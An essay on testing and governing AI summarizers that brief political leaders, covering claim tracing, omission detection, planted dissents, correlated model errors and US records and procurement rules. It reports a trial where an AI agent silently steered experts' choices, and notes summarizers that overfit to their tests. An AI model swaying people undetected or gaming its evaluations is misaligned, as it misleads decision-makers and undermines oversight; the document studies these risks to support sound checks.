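Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomized trial at Anthropic with 50 specialists in causal inference. Each analyzed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For every major choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants did not know about the coin flip. On the four choices about method, they chose the option the agent favored 86 percent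 of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In justifying their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake, and the experts might have resisted a bad argument more. They also worked alongside the agent for the whole task, which may persuade people more than a short briefing does. But they were specialists who had the data, and a leader usually has neither the training nor the time. If a briefing's slant did sway a leader, asking the leader afterwards would probably not reveal it.

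An aide who knows that the leader sometimes opens the papers will slant summaries less, for fear of getting caught. Occasional checks don't deter a summarizer, so they help only if somebody corrects its instructions after finding an error. The agencies that wrote the papers are best placed to check the summaries against them. The fifth agency already knows what its own paper contains, and needs only a few seconds to see whether a fifty-word briefing includes its 70 percent.

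## Which tests can expose a slanted or incomplete briefing?

An agency can check how a briefing represents its own paper, but not whether the summarizer treats all agencies alike or will omit another agency's dissent next month. That requires testing the summarizer on cases where the testers already know the right answer. Tests on real policy briefings are lacking, so the available error rates come from tests on medical notes, meeting records, news and exam questions.

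### Tracing claims back to their sources

Backward tracing checks for invented claims. For each sentence in the briefing, a person or model finds the passage in the agencies' papers most likely to support it and decides whether it does. For example, "One agency estimates 70 percent, citing mines loaded at port" passes if the fifth agency's paper mentions both the figure and the mines.

Intelligence analysts already need to trace summaries to their sources, because they can't report anything without knowing where it came from. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested software that finds the supporting passages. GPT-3.5 wrote some summaries directly from the documents and others by rewriting only the key sentences that an older program had copied out. Analysts then judged whether the passages found by the software supported each summary sentence. The rewritten extracts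 were easier to trace. At least 74 percent of their sentences were fully supported for news and cyber-threat reports, but only 58.9 percent were for disaster reports. An unsupported sentence may be false, or the software may have picked the wrong passage, so a person still has to check.

Model judges also make mistakes about individual sentences. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14 percent of 492 sentences, and the weakest on up to 29 percent. If mistakes were independent, a 10 percent error rate would give a four-sentence briefing at least one wrong verdict about a third of the time. Most of these mistakes are probably wrong acceptances. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, when a model judge disagreed with two human annotators who agreed with each other, it had accepted something they rejected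 87 to 94 percent of the time.

A test can also pass a claim because the wrong paper supports it. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a made-up debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A common measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions and 0.71 to one that left Ringo out, but only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the two bad summaries fell to about 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56. Reviewers therefore need to trace a briefing's claims to each agency separately.

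Tracing a briefing's claims back to their sources cannot reveal what the briefing omits. "Most agencies put the chance at about 20 percent" passes this test because four of the five papers support it, even though it leaves out the fifth paper's finding.

### Tracing claims forward to the briefing

In forward tracing, the checker lists the claims in each agency's paper and looks for each one in the briefing. Lin and Welch split this into two judgements, whether a claim belongs in the summary and whether it is there. They used summaries written by clinicians to train a model to make the first judgement. If an office trained its checker on old briefings in the same way, the checker would learn the habits of past custodians. From documents like the 2002 white paper on Iraq, it would learn that dissents don't belong. A written rule about which dissents could change the decision is a safer guide.

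Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that a model given both texts, but no list, can hardly tell whether anything is missing. They used 495 pairs of AI-written notes of doctors' consultations. In each pair, one note was complete and the other had a single flaw, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. A model scored the notes against the transcript of the consultation. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, eight versions of this judge ranked the complete note higher in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50 to 63 percent, and guessing would give 50.

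Other tests also show that models struggle to notice missing material. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did poorly at spotting simple deletions from poems, number sequences and code changes. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), two Qwen models reviewing answer keys caught 71 and 86 percent of the wrong entries researchers had planted, but only 10 and 15 percent of the entries researchers had removed. A larger Qwen model recovered 38 percent of the missing entries, but it also proposed an average of more than five unsupported additions to each complete key.

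Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an invented claim gives the judge a sentence to examine, whereas an omission leaves nothing to examine. Their remedy is to supply something:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by importance.
3. For each remaining fact, a model decides whether the note contains it.
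4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

They also tried a single long prompt that told one model to do the listing and checking itself, with plenty of room to reason.

| Method | Flawed notes flagged (percent) | Complete notes flagged by mistake (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, score out of 10, asked eight times | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Open question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3 | 32.1 |
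| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| Listing and checking in a single prompt | 36.9 | 6.2 |

The flawed notes in the table are those missing a fact. Even the single prompt missed more than 60 percent of them, although it caught 59 percent of the most serious omissions. People may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The doctors did equally badly with plain errors, so unlike the models, they were not worse at catching omissions than at catching errors.

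How a checker combines its verdicts affects how many flawed briefings it catches. A briefing that includes 37 of 38 claims has a coverage score of 97 percent, even if the missing claim is the 70 percent estimate. In one comparison, Fox and colleagues' rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent of the flawed notes, while averaging the same verdicts into a score caught 7.6 percent, with equally few false alarms. But the rule depends on knowing which facts are critical. Two leading models agreed on this only slightly more than chance would predict until the researchers gave them written criteria.

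Of the two working methods, the step-by-step method caught none of the cases where the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, and the single prompt caught 7 percent. A test that checks only whether a dissent is present would also have passed the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which put its uranium dissent in a distant annex. The checker should therefore record where each dissent appears.

The test should also allow "partly" as a result. For example, "One agency is more concerned", with no figure, would be a partial answer. *Beyond Omission* (2026) listed in advance the information that each answer needed, then compared models' answers in Bengali and English. Counting omissions showed no clear difference between the languages, but measuring how well the answers covered the required information showed that two of the three models did worse in Bengali.

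### Can software score slant and coverage?

Some tools detect biased wording, usually without seeing any source. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model examine news text for loaded language, weak evidence and framing, and then debate the doubtful cases. On 4,121 sentences labelled by experts, the system found 85 percent of the biased ones, and 87 percent of the sentences it flagged were biased. The researchers then sorted 100 randomly chosen misses by hand and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing. The system had only the published text, so it could not check what a writer had left out.

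A checker with the agencies' papers is better able to detect slant, provided it compares them with the briefing. "One agency takes a higher view (70 percent)" contains no loaded words, and its slant shows only beside the original sentence about ships loading mines. One possible test is to have a judge rate the urgency of each passage separately, without knowing which is the summary, and then compare the ratings. Researchers have used a similar comparison to measure changes of tone in summaries of product reviews.

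The judge should not see the agencies' names either. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), fourteen models judged literary passages. Labelling AI-written passages as human moved the models' preferences by 25.8 percentage points and changed their explanations, although the passages were identical.

Other tools give a summary an overall score for coverage or faithfulness. To find out which of these scores to trust, Ri and colleagues had people mark the important passages in political articles, then built 370 summaries from known mixtures of real and false points, so they knew the correct score for each. A small model that graded coverage from 1 to 5 correlated well with the correct scores (0.71), while one older automatic measure had a correlation of only 0.09. For faithfulness, a specialized tool called AlignScore reached 0.65. A general model reached 0.71 but, given two summaries of the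 same article, picked the more faithful one only 54 percent of the time. Choosing between two drafts, which an office preparing a briefing usually needs to do, is harder than roughly ranking many summaries.

*LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares fourteen metrics on seven sets of summaries and finds that those that count shared words do worse as documents get longer. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models were also poor at predicting how people would rate summaries of public opinion. Models are better at checking whether a summary contains a listed point than at guessing whether somebody would feel represented, and the first skill is more useful for a briefing. In the study of meeting summaries, the model judge agreed with people on whether a given fact appeared about as well as they agreed with each other.

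### Changing the papers and comparing the briefings

Unlike tracing, which examines one briefing, perturbation tests look for patterns in the summarizer's output. A tester changes something that shouldn't matter, runs the summarizer again and compares the results. Because two runs on identical papers can differ, the tester first has to repeat the unchanged case several times to measure the chance variation.

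To test whether the order of five agencies' papers affects the briefing, the tester runs the summarizer on five rotations, which put each paper in each position once. The tester records whether each agency's figure and main reason appear in each briefing. If the fifth agency's reason disappears when its paper is third, the summarizer has the order bias that Cunningham and colleagues found in parliamentary debates.

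**Names.** The tester swaps the names on two papers and leaves the text unchanged. Models react to names when giving opinions. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) recounts an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". A summarizer only has to report a view, so the effect may be smaller, but the test takes little effort. It can fail if the text itself reveals the author, as "our attachés at the port" would. The leader may have good reason to trust one agency more, but the summarizer should still describe the same evidence the same way.

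**The side in the minority.** The tester reverses the disagreement, so that four agencies are alarmed and one is calm. The new case has to be equally important to the decision, or a good summarizer might rightly treat it differently. For example, the four could estimate 75, 80, 80 and 85 percent and the fifth 30, with a leader who mobilizes only above two in three. The calm dissent then changes the decision once it gets about 27 percent of the weight, the same share the alarmed dissent needed. A summarizer that keeps the alarmed dissenter and drops the calm one leans toward action.

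An office could also adapt the trick question from Choi and colleagues, who asked about opposing votes when nobody had cast any. It would give the summarizer five papers that agree, ask who dissented, and check whether it names an agency.

A tester can also change the papers and keep the briefing fixed. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses a language model's ability to calculate how probable any text is. In the blockade example, the tester would calculate the finished briefing's probability given the five papers, then change the fifth agency's 70 percent to 60 and calculate it again. The change should make the briefing less probable if it contains the 70, and should make little difference if it doesn't.

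The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in one fact. The measure gave the summary with the omission the higher warning score in 76 to 83 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, compared with 64 percent for the best method that examined only the text. But rewording the fact also changed the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the measure's figure to about 60 percent. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

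Perturbation tests miss any fault that stays the same through every change to the input. For example, a summarizer that drops all lone dissents, whatever their author, position or direction, will pass these tests.

### Planting dissents

To test whether a summarizer leaves out dissent, a tester can write a dissenting paper, add it to a set of papers and see whether its view appears in the briefing. The result is easy to check because the tester knows what to look for, and a person can quickly spot a figure such as "70 percent" in a fifty-word briefing.

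The number of test cases determines how low a drop rate the test can reliably detect. If the summarizer drops 5 percent of dissents, the chance that it keeps all of 59 planted dissents is 0.95^59, or about 0.048, so 59 cases give about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one drop. If all 59 survive, the office can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5 percent. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 cases. If the checker notices only half of the drops, detecting the 5 percent rate takes 119 cases instead of 59.

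This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the real ones. Fifty-nine rewordings of one paper would count for much less than 59 papers on different subjects. The dissents also need to vary in prominence, because a test that plants only headline figures would miss a summarizer that drops only footnotes. If one dissent in eight is in a footnote and the summarizer drops 40 percent of those and nothing else, it omits 5 percent of all dissents.

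The same cases can serve as the perturbation tests. There are 50 cases when each of five agencies takes a turn as the dissenter in each of five positions, once alarmed and once calm. If the omitted dissents come mostly from one agency, or are mostly alarmed or mostly calm, the office learns what kind of slant the summarizer has.

The checkers also need to be tested with planted errors. To measure how many omissions its forward tracing catches, an office has to remove facts from good briefings and count how many of the removals the tracing finds. Removing a fact completely is hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44 percent of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still implied elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

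### Comparing several summarizers

Comparing briefings can expose slant or omissions without a planted answer. Several summarizers receive the same papers, and a person looks up any claim that appears in one briefing but not in another. The test's value depends on whether the summarizers make different mistakes.

If two summarizers each miss 10 percent of dissents and their misses are independent, both miss the same 1 percent. If the second misses 60 percent of the dissents that the first missed, both miss the same 6 percent. In general, when each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p × (1 − p). In this example, that share is 1 percent when r is 0 and 10 percent when r is 1.

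Current models' errors are far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies when they judge AI answers. At that correlation, two summarizers that each miss 10 percent of items would both miss the same 4.8 percent or so. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar average, 0.39, for a panel of nine models, which was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

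*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. Models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

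Buying a second model from another company doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family made errors at least as similar to the original judge's as a checker from the same family did. The combination with the least similar errors, a hesitant model and a decisive one, improved most, by 10 points, while the one with the most similar errors gained 3. The study compared only six combinations, but it suggests that an office should measure which mistakes a second model shares with its first before choosing it.

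Comparing summarizers may work even less well for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If three summarizers give similar estimates of their own for the probability of a blockade, their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single estimate.

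All of these figures come from exam questions, fact-checking, forecasts and ratings. How often two summarizers drop the same dissent remains unmeasured.

How the office combines the drafts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of them and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Voting discarded correct answers that only a few models had found, just as a careless briefing drops a dissent. Nobody can tell which of the fifteen models is right on a legal question without already knowing the law, but a person can check a briefing draft by opening the fifth agency's paper to see whether the 70 percent is there. The office should therefore look up every claim in any draft, however few of the drafts share it.

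### Secret papers and short deadlines

Most of this evidence comes from open material. Even B and colleagues, who wrote for analysts, used public data sets that resembled analysts' work. An office can't assume that error rates measured on such data will hold for secret papers. Fox and colleagues' single prompt flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10. This rule falsely flagged 6.2 percent of the complete notes in their test set. On real notes from commercial products, it would have flagged 44.2 percent of those that a review panel had cleared.

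Secrecy also limits who and what can do the checking. A classified network may have only one approved model, which rules out comparing models from different companies. Forward tracing is easier to divide among checkers, because someone with access to the fifth agency's paper can look for its claims in the briefing without seeing the other four. Invented papers avoid these limits and can be made as realistic as the testers like, but a more realistic paper would be more dangerous if it got out of the test, as the false report about the Chinese ship shows. Planted dissents therefore belong on a separate copy of the system.

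The office can run planted dissents and perturbation tests in quiet weeks because they measure the summarizer. Nobody will run 59 cases before the morning meeting in a crisis, and only the tracing has to happen that day. Joshi and colleagues' full system took 16.5 seconds per article, compared with 1.6 for a single pass by one model. At 16.5 seconds each, 59 cases would take about a quarter of an hour. Fox and colleagues' single prompt cost less than five cents per note.

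People's time is scarcer. Somebody has to examine every flag, and staff will soon stop looking if a test wrongly flags a third of good briefings, as the yes-or-no question did with medical notes. The quiet-week results also no longer apply once the model changes, so an office has to repeat the tests before it switches and have people free to read the failures.

### Summarizers that learn the test

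Once an office uses a test to choose or adjust its summarizer, the test becomes a less reliable guide, because the adjustments may fix only the test cases and not the weakness. Fox and colleagues saw this when they let software rewrite the instructions for their checkers' step-by-step method and keep whichever version scored best. That version scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 consultations the software had not used.

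Summarizers trained on top-scoring drafts run the same risk. Ri and colleagues used one model to choose the drafts and another to grade the final results, so that the summarizer could not score well just by matching one grader's quirks. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two graders will still share some quirks, so human readers need to check a sample, as they did in Ri and colleagues' study.

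An office can also keep some planted cases away from whoever adjusts the summarizer, and replace them once the results have influenced a decision. Famous disputes make bad test cases. Every large model's training data probably covers the dispute over aluminum tubes in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, so a summarizer may keep the Energy Department's dissent because that dissent later proved correct. An invented dispute, such as one over a fictional strait, avoids this problem.

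## Which rules could hold the curator to account?

An office that finds its summarizer dropping dissents can fix it, ignore the result or stop testing. Governments already limit what human curators may do with other people's analysis, mostly through rules that predate language models. Some would work for a summarizer almost unchanged, but others leave gaps that matter more when software writes the briefing.

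### Dissent in the agency's own words

An agency that disagrees with a judgment in a U.S. National Intelligence Estimate can attach its own view in a footnote or text box. The dissenting agency writes the text, so it doesn't depend on the majority to describe its position fairly. But this protects the dissent only within the estimate. When officials turned the 2002 estimate on Iraq into a white paper three days later, they left out the Air Force's footnote on drones. An AI summarizer always produces a shorter text, so a right to dissent that covers only the full document would give little protection.

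The right could apply to the briefing too. Each agency would write a line of up to twelve words, such as "We estimate 70 percent; ships loaded mines at two bases in March." An ordinary program would add the line after the model finished, so the model could not reword it. If all five agencies used their lines, a fifty-word briefing would grow to as many as 110 words, which takes about half a minute to read. The lines would have to be exempt from the word limit, or an aide could get them cut by asking for a shorter text.

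Intelligence Community Directive 203 imposes wider duties. Congress ordered standards of this kind in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate on Iraq. They appear in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The director approved them again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Among other things, analysts should:

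- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including possible bias;
- explain what makes a judgment uncertain;
- keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments;
- assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have large effects;
- bring significant differences between agencies to the reader's attention;
- make sure that the reader receives the message the analyst meant to send.

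The sentence "Agencies put the chance of a blockade at about 20 percent" would violate the duty on differences between agencies, even if the figure were accurate. But it fits another of the directive's standards, that analysts should put first a clear main message drawn collectively from all their judgments. An official who based a summarizer's instructions on that standard alone would get the 20 percent sentence, so the instructions also need the duty on differences. The directive also doesn't define its levels of confidence, and agencies use them inconsistently, so a summarizer that merges two agencies' "low confidence" judgments may be combining different levels of confidence.

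The directive applies to the intelligence agencies, so a White House aide would not violate it by condensing five papers that all met the standards into a briefing that met none of those standards.

Enforcement is slow. Agencies review samples of their own work, and ODNI reviews products from all of them and reports to Congress. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, who may arbitrate or start an inquiry, but analysts outside ODNI normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. That process would take too long to correct a briefing on a blockade. Slow checks suit a summarizer better than an aide, because a summarizer with fixed instructions tends to repeat its mistakes, and an inquiry can still prevent later ones. But analysts can complain only about briefings they have seen, and few see the ones the leader reads.

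### Approval and the right of reply

The simplest way to learn whether a briefing conveys what an analyst meant is to ask the analyst. Gordon Gray's colleagues in the Eisenhower White House could object to the record of a meeting once they had read it. An office with a summarizer could ask for objections earlier, before the leader sees the text:

1. Each agency receives the sentences that describe its own paper, their place in the briefing, and the count of agencies on each side.
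2. By a deadline, it approves them or proposes a correction, citing the passage in its paper that supports the change.
3. If the office rejects the correction, the agency's wording appears beside the office's.
4. If the agency still objects, its head can take the dispute to the leader.

The fifth agency would not need clearance to read the other four papers, because it would check only its own sentences.

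A model can redraft a briefing in seconds, but if it rewrites the whole text to fix one sentence, it may also change sentences that other agencies have already approved. The office should lock approved sentences, regenerate only the disputed one and automatically compare the new version with the old. In September 2002, such a comparison would have shown the State Department's analysts that their sentence on uranium had moved about 60 pages from the claim it disputed.

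Critics of approval rules worry that advocates will bargain the text into vagueness. Henry Jackson's subcommittee made a similar charge against Eisenhower's Planning Board, and in 1951 everyone could sign the phrase "serious possibility" because it meant something different to each of them. That happens when everyone has to accept the same sentence. Here, the four agencies with low estimates would have no say over the sentence about 70 percent, and each agency would have to give a number.

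An agency could still word its own sentence vaguely to avoid blame, or use the correction round to claim more than its paper does. Requiring a citation limits the exaggeration. The procedure doesn't prevent vague wording, but the leader would know which agency was responsible and could call its head.

Direct access to the leader should be limited. If each of the five agencies disputed one briefing in ten, independently of the others, the leader would face at least one dispute in 41 percent of briefings. Most disputes should therefore reach the leader as a line of text, and only those that could change the decision should lead to a meeting.

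Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, a member of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff who disagrees with the chairman's advice to the president can submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must present together with his own. The Act also requires procedures to keep these opinions from unduly delaying the chairman's advice.

The chairman also risks his reputation if he describes a colleague's view badly. A summarizer has no reputation to lose, so the threat of an appeal can influence only a person. Each briefing should therefore name an official who is accountable for it.

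### Keeping advice out of the summary

George wanted the custodian to have no policy of his own to promote. ODNI follows a similar principle with its ombuds, who may hold no other post there, "to preserve neutrality". Applied to AI, the rule would bar a system that summarizes the agencies' papers from also recommending a course of action.

A leader could easily break this rule without noticing, for example by typing "So should I mobilize?" after reading the blockade briefing. George's custodian would send for the advisers. A chatbot will usually answer unless its instructions forbid it, and no agency will get a chance to reply. The summarizer should answer only questions about what the papers contain and refer requests for advice to the agencies that wrote them.

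A leader could still ask a machine for its opinion. Moens and Burke both found that a custodian's advice does little harm when colleagues know about it and can argue back. An office could run an advisory system separately, label its output as AI advice and circulate it to the agencies like any other paper. The advisory system should preferably use a different model from the summarizer, because one model's leaning toward force could affect both the summary and the advice, and each would seem to confirm the other.

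George's other bans apply less directly to software. He thought an aide who had defended a policy in public would be reluctant to reopen it. A model that drafted yesterday's press statement has no such pride, and it starts afresh with each briefing unless the office lets it keep a memory of earlier work. The people in charge of it don't start afresh, so the official who writes its instructions should not belong to any of the five agencies, speak for the policy in public or look after the leader's political standing.

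Separation is useful only alongside the protections for dissent, since a curator can still steer a leader by choosing which facts to report.

### Which drafts does the office have to keep?

An office can rarely reconstruct why a human aide chose one phrase over another. An AI summarizer's work is easier to examine if the office has kept the source papers, the instructions, the model's version and settings, and every draft. Every draft matters because an aide can request twenty and forward the one that suits him.

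American departments follow the Federal Records Act, and the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how the Act covers AI. Whether AI material is a record depends on circumstances such as whether officials relied on it in a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a record. A briefing that a cabinet secretary had read and acted on would almost certainly be one.

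An agency probably wouldn't have to keep the nineteen rejected drafts. Preliminary drafts that nobody circulates are often not records, and even if they are, an agency can treat them as "intermediary" and destroy them once the final version exists. It is less clear whether the instructions must be kept. A prompt is likely to be a record if somebody saves it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes, but an aide who types it into a commercial chatbot and saves only the answer may never create a record of it. Commercial models are not records either, so an office that wants to rerun a briefing has to note the model's version itself.

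Each agency decides where to draw these lines, and Wilkinson describes the result as a gray area open to many interpretations. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to decide by risk which outputs to keep, along with the prompts, inputs and sources behind them. A briefing that might lead to a mobilization would presumably count as high-risk. Drafts are easy to store, since twenty fifty-word drafts total a thousand words.

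The president's staff come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made a president's official papers public property. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Act unconstitutional on April 1, 2026, and the White House then narrowed what its staff had to preserve. According to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), by CREW, a watchdog group that sued, staff had to keep work messages on personal devices only if these were the sole record of an official action or otherwise "unique". The White House encouraged them to write up the messages in an email or memo instead of saving them. So the person who wrote the summary decided what to keep, and the original messages could then disappear.

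Judge John Bates blocked the policy on May 20. His order binds White House offices and staff but not the president or vice president. The administration has appealed. Johnson (2026) reports in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* that it claims papers created in the White House belong to Trump. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes judges pressing the administration's lawyer to name a limit on the president's authority over his documents. The appeal was still pending in mid-November.

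If a White House aide asks a chatbot about a blockade on official business, the order probably requires the aide to preserve the exchange, but it does not require Trump to preserve his own. On October 28, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to him about his reported conversations with Grok. They argued that official prompts by the president or his staff, and the chatbots' answers, are the property of the United States (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). The Act supports their argument, since it covers documentary material that the president or his staff create or receive in the course of official duties.

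Raskin and Garcia were concerned that Trump had consulted an error-prone chatbot about Venezuela without consulting Congress, that unsecured chatbots could expose secrets, and that a chatbot's designers could manipulate its answers. They asked for a briefing by November 11 on how the White House retains these exchanges, what its contracts with AI companies contain, and how it detects violations. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer.

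The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* reports that a White House official told Politico the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". This offers little assurance because the administration's own lawyers consider the law unconstitutional. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence shows Grok determined the operation in Venezuela. A preserved transcript would be the obvious place to look for such evidence.

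### What the government means by a neutral model

Procurement rules apply before an office starts using a model. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December, his budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to carry it out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out two principles for the language models they buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should be accurate and should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

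Truth-seeking suits the blockade briefing well, because five papers that disagree are contradictory information. Neutrality is a poor fit, because a summarizer can drop every lone dissent without favoring any ideology and still misinform the leader. Vought similarly expects, in a note, that truth-seeking will matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. Because neutrality has an exception for users, it also binds the developer but not the official who writes the instructions, who probably has more influence over any single briefing.

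The testing requirements are light. At a minimum, an agency has to request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test scores, user guides and a way to report biased answers. It may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as one in which the vendor asks the same political question twice with the two sides swapped and compares the answers. This test can show that a model argues better for one party than for the other, but not whether it would summarize a minority's paper fairly. The list of tests is open-ended, so an agency could also ask for planted dissents.

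Vought exempts national security systems from his memo, though he encourages agencies to apply its principles there too. Most briefings on a blockade would come from those systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president told the FBI and ODNI in June to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

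The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a contract clause along the same lines. The March 2026 draft gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma and let the government suspend a system and seek the costs of removing it, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft dropped the example but kept the rest of the definition (Venable, 2026). It also requires contractors to give 30 days' notice of material changes. This may be the most useful requirement for a summarizer, because the office would have time to repeat its tests before the model changed.

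Under these rules, the administration judges the neutrality of tools that may brief it. The civic groups that asked the budget office to remove Grok called its failures "patently incompatible" with the government's own requirements, but Wilkinson reports that several departments have continued to adopt it. The groups may be wrong, or the departments may not be enforcing the principles. Outsiders can't tell which without published test results.

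| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Main gap for an AI briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Intelligence agencies | Director of national intelligence | Summaries by White House staff |
| Archives guidance on AI | Departments and agencies | National Archives | Rejected drafts, unsaved prompts |
| Presidential Records Act | President and White House staff | Congress, unless courts strike it down | The May injunction leaves out the president's own chats |
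| Neutrality memo | Agencies buying models, and through contracts their vendors | White House budget office | Users' instructions, national security systems |

### Leaders who ignore the process

A president can bypass every rule in the table by not reading the briefing, or by asking a chatbot instead. Even a president who reads it may learn about a dissent and proceed anyway, as George W. Bush reportedly did with the doubts about Iraq's aluminum tubes. Presidents also appoint the officials who can change three of the four rules.

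Rules for curators can't fix this, and George never claimed his scheme could, since it depended on the president's own participation. But if the briefing gave the fifth agency's 70 percent in that agency's own words and the record shows that the leader read it, the leader can't later blame the summary. Congress and voters can then hold the right person responsible. This protection is weaker in a crisis than it sounds, because accountability comes only after the decision.

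Default settings can do a little more. If briefings include dissents by default, a president who wants them left out would have to order the change, and staff would know about it.

### Agencies that are afraid to dissent

These protections work only if somebody has written a dissent. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances is teaching American intelligence officers that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. If so, the fifth agency may remember what happened to the last agency that contradicted the president and write 25 percent despite its evidence on the mines. A summarizer that followed every rule above would then accurately report that all five agencies put the chance between 15 and 25 percent, and the leader would be more confident than the evidence allowed.

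An office can check whether dissents suddenly stop appearing in briefings. Suppose agencies have dissented in one briefing out of five for years, and then thirty briefings pass without a dissent. If nothing had changed and the briefings were independent, the chance of this would be 0.8^30, or about one in 800. A run of subjects on which agencies agreed could also explain it, so the figure is only a reason to ask questions. Software makes the counting easy, but someone with enough independence has to receive the results, and ODNI's ombuds reports to a deputy of a director whom the president appoints.

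Analysts could also submit private estimates. The briefing might then report, without naming anyone, that 33 of 40 analysts put the chance below 25 percent and seven put it above 50. This protects individuals better than a footnote does, but the leader can no longer summon and question the dissenters, and there is no record of who raised false alarms. In a team of three specialists on one strait, everyone could still guess who gave the high figure.

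Good record-keeping makes this problem worse. A complete log of papers, corrections and refused approvals lets an investigator reconstruct how a dissent disappeared, but it also gives a vindictive official a list of dissenters. The office could store the names separately from the text, with the ombuds or a court controlling access. Analysts would have to trust that arrangement before they wrote anything, and a government that has publicly punished dissent will struggle to earn that trust through a storage rule.
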